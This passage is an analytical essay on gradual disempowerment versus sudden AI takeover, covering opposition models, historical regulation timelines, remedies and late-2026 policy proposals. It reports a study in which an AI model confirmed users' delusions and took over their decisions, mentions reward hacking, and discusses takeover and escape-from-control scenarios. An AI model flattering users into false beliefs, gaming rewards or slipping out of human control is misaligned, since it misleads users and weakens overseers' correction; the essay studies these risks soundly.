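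People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. People who expect superhuman AI might instead prevent it, by restricting it before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls a social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity". He expects countries to diverge because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly.

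The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain why opposition might fail: strikes, votes and uprisings work largely because institutions need people, and AI would reduce that need. The Luddites are also a poor example of successful resistance, since Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, soldiers put the movement down, and the machines stayed in use. The Swing rioters had more success, as the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

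Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the societies that escaped earlier technological traps are the ones still around to discuss them. His argument suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the people who resist would win.

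### Early and late opposition

A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that competition raises the share of important decisions made by AI by five percentage points a year. Organised opposition could lower it by ten points a year if nobody depended on AI, but opposition weakens as dependence grows. If AI makes a share s of the decisions, the yearly change in percentage points is:

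5 − 10 × (1 − s)

Suppose AI's share of decisions grows by five percentage points a year when nobody resists, and opponents can take back less as that share rises. When AI makes 30% of the decisions, they can take back seven points a year, so its share falls by two. At 50% they can take back five, so the share stays the same. At 70% they can take back only three, so it keeps rising despite their efforts. Without resistance, AI starting from nothing reaches 50% after ten years. The same movement would therefore succeed if it started in year eight but fail if it started in year 12.

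These numbers are invented, and opposition might grow stronger, at least for a while, as more people lose their jobs. But the model shows why examples of successful resistance cannot settle the dispute, since almost all of them come from societies that still needed the people who were resisting.

### How long correction has taken

The ozone layer is probably the most encouraging example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and CFC production has since almost ended.

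The response to tobacco took much longer. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the major American manufacturers did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998. They spent much of the time in between disputing the evidence.

Social media is the closest of these cases to AI. Australia's parliament voted in 2024 to bar children under 16 from having accounts, and the ban took effect in December 2025. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the regulator's first results. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of those who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026)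 reports statistically significant falls in account ownership on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

The government gave a more flattering figure, saying that companies had removed more than 5 million under-16s' accounts (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). But one child can have several accounts and can open another after a removal, so the number of removals is a poor measure of whether the ban achieved its aim.

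In June the Australian government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand documents from companies. A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the government was reportedly preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). Even the higher fine is only about US$70 million, roughly what Meta took in every four hours in 2024.

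American courts have imposed larger costs. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. American law largely protects companies from responsibility for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

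A federal trial in Oakland over many states' claims against Meta ended in August without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* instead describes a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, which the judge approved the same day. Either sum is about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been expected to testify before the jury, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), but the deal meant he did not have to. Meta has since settled another case, avoiding a November trial, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is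 addictive, averting November trial*.

The table shows the time from a prominent early warning to a major legal response. The starting dates are debatable, especially for social media. That date is 2017, when Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said publicly that its designers had exploited a weakness in human psychology.

| Problem | Warning | Response | Years | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
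| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 treaty | 13 | The ozone hole should heal in about 2066 |
| Smoking | 1950 | 1998 American settlement | 48 | About one American adult in nine still smokes |
| Addictive feeds | 2017 | 2026 verdict and settlement | 9 | Companies can still rank adults' feeds by engagement |

The response to social media supports Jedlička in one respect. Experiments in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram found small average benefits, but parliaments and juries still acted. Societies can react before anyone has measured a large harm, though they may then act against the wrong thing.

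The most important weakness in the comparison with AI is that governments did not depend on cigarettes or spray cans to draft laws or assess taxes, so they could restrict these products and carry on working as before. Restricting AI would be much more disruptive for a government that relied on it for such work. The social media cases also had children as victims and a few well-known companies as defendants, whereas someone whose vote slowly came to matter less would have no one obvious to sue.

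### What people notice in a conversation

Researchers have begun to look for loss of control in the way people use AI. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how far each conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic gives these rates for the most severe category:

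| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. At the rate for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

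These ratings describe the potential for harm, since the researchers could not see what most users did next. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, they found signs that the user had acted on a distorted belief. The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated a moderate case as severe would still count as agreeing. The study also did not compare Claude with human advisers, who sometimes call a friend's partner "toxic" too.

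Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. This trend could be measured only in conversations that users had chosen to rate, and its cause is unknown. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more than usual. Their approval fell below the usual level when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written, and some expressed regret ("it wasn't me"). But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations highly.

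People can notice a bad decision once it harms them, but they may never get such a warning about a false belief. A company that judged its product by customers' immediate approval would be misled in both cases. *Who's in Charge?* found a similar weakness in a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

This is evidence about individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole institutions. Even if an AI gave good advice in every conversation, employers could still replace the people it advised. An MIT study of more than 20 companies is more relevant to institutions because it describes employees who now supervise AI. Such employees may have little control over the AI's decisions, even if the organisation chart puts them in charge. Someone who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour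 day, for example, has 72 seconds for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and the practical ability to refuse. A company could check some of this by recording how often its supervisors overrule the AI and whether they were right to do so.

### Would loyal AI help?

AI itself could help people notice that they were losing control. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) that most of the problem would go away if everyone had a capable AI representative that faithfully pursued their interests. It could earn a person as good a return on their savings as anyone else got, and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. Greenblatt added that people would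 need these representatives before they lost their influence.

Kulveit had already criticised answers of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), complaining that people keep moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. When he discusses the economy, they expect the state to redistribute the gains, and when he discusses the state, they expect some other institution to hold it to account. Leaving everything to future AI can be another way of putting the problem off.

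Greenblatt's proposal is more specific than that, because it explains how people would get their information and what they could do with it. But it does not make people needed again. A representative can tell a redundant worker that her bargaining position is getting worse but may be unable to improve it. Rich people and companies might also pay for more or better representation, much as they hire better lawyers today.

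Loyal and reliable AI systems could even speed up the loss of control. People would hand far more work to a system that never made mistakes or betrayed them than to one they had to keep checking. Each decision to delegate would be a good one, but in ten years people might have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

The Claude study found that Claude was mostly doing what users asked, such as telling them what to do or writing their messages, rather than pushing them into anything. An assistant that cared about their longer-term interests might have first asked what they wanted to say, but the ratings suggest that many users would have liked it less. Developers who train models to please customers in the moment will therefore tend to produce assistants whose loyalty speeds up delegation. A representative that sometimes resisted its user's requests would be more useful against gradual disempowerment,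 but it would be harder to sell.

### When change outruns the response

All the corrections in the table took at least nine years. Societies may have less time to correct a loss of control to AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers speed up.

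Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast and METR's finding are not fully independent.

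If the forecast is right, superhuman AI could arrive within 13 months. Australia took about 20 months after passing its age limit to publish the first data on whether it worked.

The earlier model shows why speed matters so much. If competition adds g points a year and opposition can remove at most ten, opposition stops working once AI's share of decisions passes 1 − g/10. Dividing that share by the yearly increase gives the time available:

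| Points added each year | Share at which opposition stops working | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 40 |
| 4 | 60% | 15 |
| 8 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the pace from four points a year to eight cuts the time from 15 years to two and a half. AI reaches any given share twice as fast, and opponents fail at a much lower share because they have more to undo each year.

METR's estimate measures how quickly models improve, whereas the table concerns how quickly people hand over decisions, so the estimate does not show that society has moved down a row. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to hand over decisions much more slowly than models improve. Existing rules may cover some new abilities, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI could also improve safety testing and defences. A regulator who used AI might work faster, though public consultations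 and court appeals would still take months or years.

Fast change is also easier to see. If a profession lost 2% of its jobs every year, people could blame interest rates or a bad summer, but people would notice if it lost half of them within months. Jedlička's backlash is therefore more likely in a fast transition, but there is less time to turn it into an enforceable law.

In the slow account, people have decades to notice mistakes and reverse individual steps. If the same changes took only two or three years, a parliament might get one chance to respond, or none, and the slow and sudden accounts would describe much the same event. This is close to Christiano's view that a takeover would soon follow the loss of control. The accounts would still differ on the cause, since ordinary competition could produce a fast loss of control even if no AI system sought power.

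### What would make the loss permanent

A society that failed to correct the process in time might still recover later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, points out that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who says that a loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent a later recovery.

Many of the losses in the gradual account would not meet this standard on their own. A country with no accountants left could train new ones in several years. It could tax or seize a fortune. People used to letting machines decide could drop the habit, or their children could. These losses would last only if something stopped people from reversing them.

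Dependence on AI is one possible obstacle to correction. The analysis describes an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical access to switch off its AI but has no workable way to continue without it. If the AI ran a city's hospitals and food deliveries, switching it off could kill people within days, while training people to replace it would take years. This is a strong reason to delay, though people could still take the work back a piece at a time if nothing prevented them from starting.

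Societies would also need to identify the systems causing the trouble, have the authority to stop them and be able to isolate them from everything else. Safeguards that look separate could fail together. A regulator that checked companies with the same model the companies used might miss the same problems they did, and a backup that relied on the same data centre as the main system would fail if that data centre did.

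Force is the more durable obstacle. Automated police and armies that obeyed a small group, or nobody, could stop people from even beginning to rebuild what they had lost. People might also stop wanting their influence back, as Sahoo fears, but that alone would make the loss permanent only if it stayed true of nearly everyone, including future generations. So a gradual loss of control could happen without violence but still need the threat of violence to become permanent.

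Before that point, correction depends on whether people can reverse their decisions in practice. The failure-mode analysis recommends independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills and tested procedures for switching over. A hospital could work without its AI one day a month to find out what its doctors had forgotten. Such precautions cost money even in years when nobody needs them, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to drop them early. It would then keep the legal right to switch the system off but might no longer be able to manage without it.

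## Do the two kinds of risk compete for attention and remedies?

People who fear a sudden takeover and people who fear a slow decline may be competing for money and officials' time, since backup systems, outside tests and new regulators all need both. They may also want measures that undo each other, because the controls that would best contain a dangerous AI system could put more power in fewer hands.

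### Two accusations

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argued in 2025 that fear of an all-powerful AI distracts policymakers from the particular problems that existing uses of AI cause. Drexler made a similar complaint about grey goo in 2004. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a milder version of the argument from a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

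Others complain that people use present harms to dismiss catastrophe. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, objects that such critics want to push aside the question of catastrophe. The objection is reasonable, because present harms are little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. A town with dangerous potholes may also need a flood barrier, because the potholes don't make a flood less likely.

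The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* puts the dispute in economic terms. People who buy more butter usually buy less margarine, because the two are substitutes, while printers and ink are complements and sell together. Worries about AI could also be complements, since someone who learns that companies sell systems they don't fully understand has a reason to worry about both unfair loan decisions and an AI takeover.

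### Why slow harms attract less notice

Li and colleagues argue that vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents can hide harms that build up, and give three reasons. The first is that a catastrophe is easier to picture and an incident easier to inspect. Anyone can copy a chatbot's instructions for making a poison and show them to a regulator, but there may be no single answer to show if the chatbot gradually makes someone less willing to consider other opinions.

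Slow harms are also harder to blame on anything in particular. If a council's housing decisions become harsher after it starts using AI, the cause may be the software, a smaller budget or a new manager. Finally, they are harder to measure. A company can test in an afternoon whether a model gives out dangerous instructions, but to study a slow change it has to decide what to measure, for how long, and compared with what.

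Li and colleagues call the resulting mistake "trajectory neglect". They argue that slow harms aren't less important just because they are harder to see, but they don't claim that these harms are worse than existential threats. Their reasons explain well why a safety team might overlook slow harms, but don't show that the team would pay more attention to them if nobody talked about extinction, since the harms would be just as hard to measure.

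### What frightening headlines do

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction charge so far. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

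The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
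| How much immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their worry about immediate harms. The only result suggesting distraction (−0.42) only just missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not repeat it. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

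The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make readers forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. People also rated the harms separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Parliaments and foundations have limited time and money, so they have to choose. The distraction charge is largely about these choices, which the experiments did not study. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

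Even a budget is not always fixed. Suppose a government spends $50 million a year on AI safety, half of it on present harms. Ministers frightened by stories about extinction then double the budget, but spend only 30% of the new total on present harms. Spending on present harms would rise from $25 million to $30 million, even though its share fell. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow spending and legislation over time. They could start from a classification like the one in *Worldwide AI ethics*, which sorts 200 sets of guidelines by whether they address short-term problems, long-term ones or both.

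Campaigners against an AI takeover might do better if they also talked about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to see themselves in the story. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, they found more concern when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

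### What the papers on doom leave out

A different criticism is that doom scenarios get more attention than their arguments deserve. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 publications. After removing duplicates and unsuitable ones, they studied the remaining 81 for assumptions that the writers rarely defended.

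Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans and used its success in games and benchmarks as evidence of general ability. Many also assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware, without explaining how. Exact probabilities were common too. One paper suggested that a certain kind of AI agent could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, while another put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look precise.

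The most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the companies that own the infrastructure. Most described AI as though it developed by itself. A forecast that ignores companies can't explain why anyone would build a dangerous system or what might stop them.

The criticism about consciousness applies to some papers but not to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI takeover, which doesn't depend on AI having feelings. The sample also leaves out much of the debate, including Christiano's and Critch's stories, which gave companies and competition a central place but were published online, and Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment, which appeared after the September 2024 search.

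Bareis and colleagues also argue that attention is limited, so attention given to one possible future is taken from another or from a present problem, but they assume this rather than measure it. They do show that fear of extinction has reached politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about it to the European Parliament in 2023. California's bill SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for some harms. Critics said the bill steered debate towards speculative threats. But testing and liability can also help people with more ordinary worries, if the law covers the harms they care about.

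### Remedies for one danger or both

The table shows how the main remedies bear on each kind of risk.

| Remedy | Sudden takeover by AI | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Could find dangerous behaviour before release | Helps if testers follow people and institutions over time |
| Incident reports | Reveal failed attempts | Help if people can report a pattern |
| Liability | Penalises early accidents | Works where someone can trace the harm |
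| Limits on pace | Give researchers time to find faults | Give societies time to pass and enforce laws |
| Technical alignment | Addresses the main cause | Helps less if obedient AI still replaces people |
| Advertising and privacy rules | Do little | Reduce attention capture and surveillance |
| Redistribution | Does little | Protects income better than influence |
| Central control of computing power | Leaves fewer places to build a dangerous system | Could concentrate power |
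| Open models and more competition | Could spread dangerous systems | Could spread power more widely |

The first four can serve both concerns, but often only if their designers plan for it. A test that checks a model's answers one at a time may find bomb instructions but will miss flattery that continues over a month. Li and colleagues want companies that sell AI for regular personal advice to provide evidence about long-term use and to say which uses they haven't tested. They also want people to be able to report a sequence of events without having to pick out one offending sentence. An incident form that asks for the date and time of the failure doesn't suit such reports.

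Liability has a different weakness, which is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. After a successful takeover, there might be no court left to make it pay anything. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is often unclear what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful inventions. Liability is therefore most useful for the smaller, traceable accidents that might come before either kind of catastrophe.

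Slower development helps with both kinds of risk. It would give testers longer to examine each model before the next one replaced it, and voters longer to respond before institutions came to depend on AI. A general limit on pace would also delay new medicines and other benefits, so it is justified only if the danger is large enough to outweigh the delay.

Remedies that address only one danger can compete for staff and money, but one rarely hinders another. For example, a law against tracking children for advertising does not make alignment research harder. The main conflict is over the last two rows of the table.

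### Watching everyone to stop one person

Bostrom makes the strongest case for drastic controls in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000 people. If each tried to destroy a city, 80 cities would be lost even if the police stopped 99% of them, and eight if the police stopped 99.9%.

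Ordinary policing is nowhere near that reliable, so Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send police or a drone. At $140 a person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of the world's output. He thinks societies might gradually adopt most of this system without any emergency, because each new kind of monitoring was convenient.

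Bostrom thinks that a general solution would need both surveillance inside each country and a global authority able to overrule governments, including those whose constitutions protect privacy. Without that authority, countries might use a dangerous technology against one another, and a country that refused to monitor its citizens could shelter somebody planning an attack.

He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball and whether, on balance, people should build such a system. He also concedes that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

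That concession matters because the remedy could do more lasting harm than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Humanity could recover from the death of 15% of its population, which Bostrom counts as devastation, but not from a world government that nobody could ever remove. The Panopticon would also be far more thorough than the facial recognition that Chinese police have used against unrest.

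### Counting computers instead of people

Controls on AI don't have to involve watching everybody or reading their messages. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, so a government could license these centres and require their owners to report what they train.

The difficulty is that training tends to get cheaper. Suppose that a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and that the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year:

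| Years from now | Cost of training the same model |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 2 | $111 million |
| 4 | $12 million |
| 6 | $1.4 million |

The rate is invented, but it illustrates how a narrow rule can become broad. At first, inspectors would need to watch a handful of companies. After six years they would need to watch almost every medium-sized business, and the case for monitoring individuals would look stronger. But the newest and most capable models might still need the largest data centres, and a delay of several years could give defenders time to prepare for older models.

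Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation", and oppose most of them. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and that having fewer suppliers would concentrate power. If most services ran on one company's model, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. In their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that nuclear controls at least had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They estimated that freely available models were only months behind the best, so restricting the best would delay wider access to similar capabilities by only months.

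Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It eventually relented, and encryption now protects online banking. Programs that find security flaws automatically have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to fix flaws before criminals could exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan want hospitals, schools and power grids to get similar help.

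The dispute with Bostrom depends partly on what kind of attack people expect. Resilience can work against a cyberattack, since a hospital can restore its records from a backup. It would fail if Bostrom's kitchen-table nuclear bomb existed, because nobody could restore a destroyed city. A biological attack falls somewhere between the two, since an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment as well as instructions, and defenders have a chance to intervene at each step. The two sides partly agree about biological attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan support better screening of orders for synthetic biology, while Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone else.

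The two sets of policies conflict most over superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open models and more competition could make a superintelligence harder to control, and call this tension "inescapable". They still recommend cautiously promoting open models and competition, while being ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect. But a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It could in principle repeal a licensing law, though licensed companies and the officials who grant licences would have reasons to defend it.

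Licensing could still be abused. The American government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A government that could also withhold permission to train models would have a stronger way to punish such a refusal. If controls on computing power turn out to be necessary, independent courts and published criteria would make it harder to use a safety rule against a company for some other reason.

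Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. It needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. A government could therefore end up with restrictions, the more dangerous remedy, because they are easier to introduce, even if most experts preferred resilience.

### Three proposals from November 2026

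In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

To enforce a limit, companies need a way to measure capability. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

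perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If p is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Reward hacking arises in that kind of training, so a limit meant to keep people in control could encourage a fault that threatens their control.

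Even with a better measure, OpenAI's proposal would not fully address gradual disempowerment. It concerns how far AI exceeds people, which matters most for a sudden takeover, but gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI is not much better than people at anything. A model no cleverer than a good accountant could replace every accountant if it were cheap enough. The limits might slow this down, but they would not stop companies from making more copies of a permitted model. An agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from new rivals, although OpenAI says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

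The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, relies more on remedies that could serve both concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories promise mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it is too weak. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations among the signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even full compliance would not cover much of the most advanced development.

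The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets the aim of laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and supports "widespread adoption" as well as protection. Someone who fears a takeover can accept both aims if the systems are safe, but someone who fears gradual disempowerment may object that widespread adoption is how it would happen. Reliable shutdown mechanisms would help only if institutions could still work after the systems were shut down.

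On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Its effect on each kind of risk would depend on the overseers' powers. A body that collected and published incident reports would take little power from anyone, and could track slow harms as well as sudden ones. One that could halt training anywhere in the world would be much better at stopping a dangerous project, but it would need inspectors in every country and the authority to overrule governments. It would be close to the global authority Bostrom describes, and people would need some way to remove its leaders if they abused their power.
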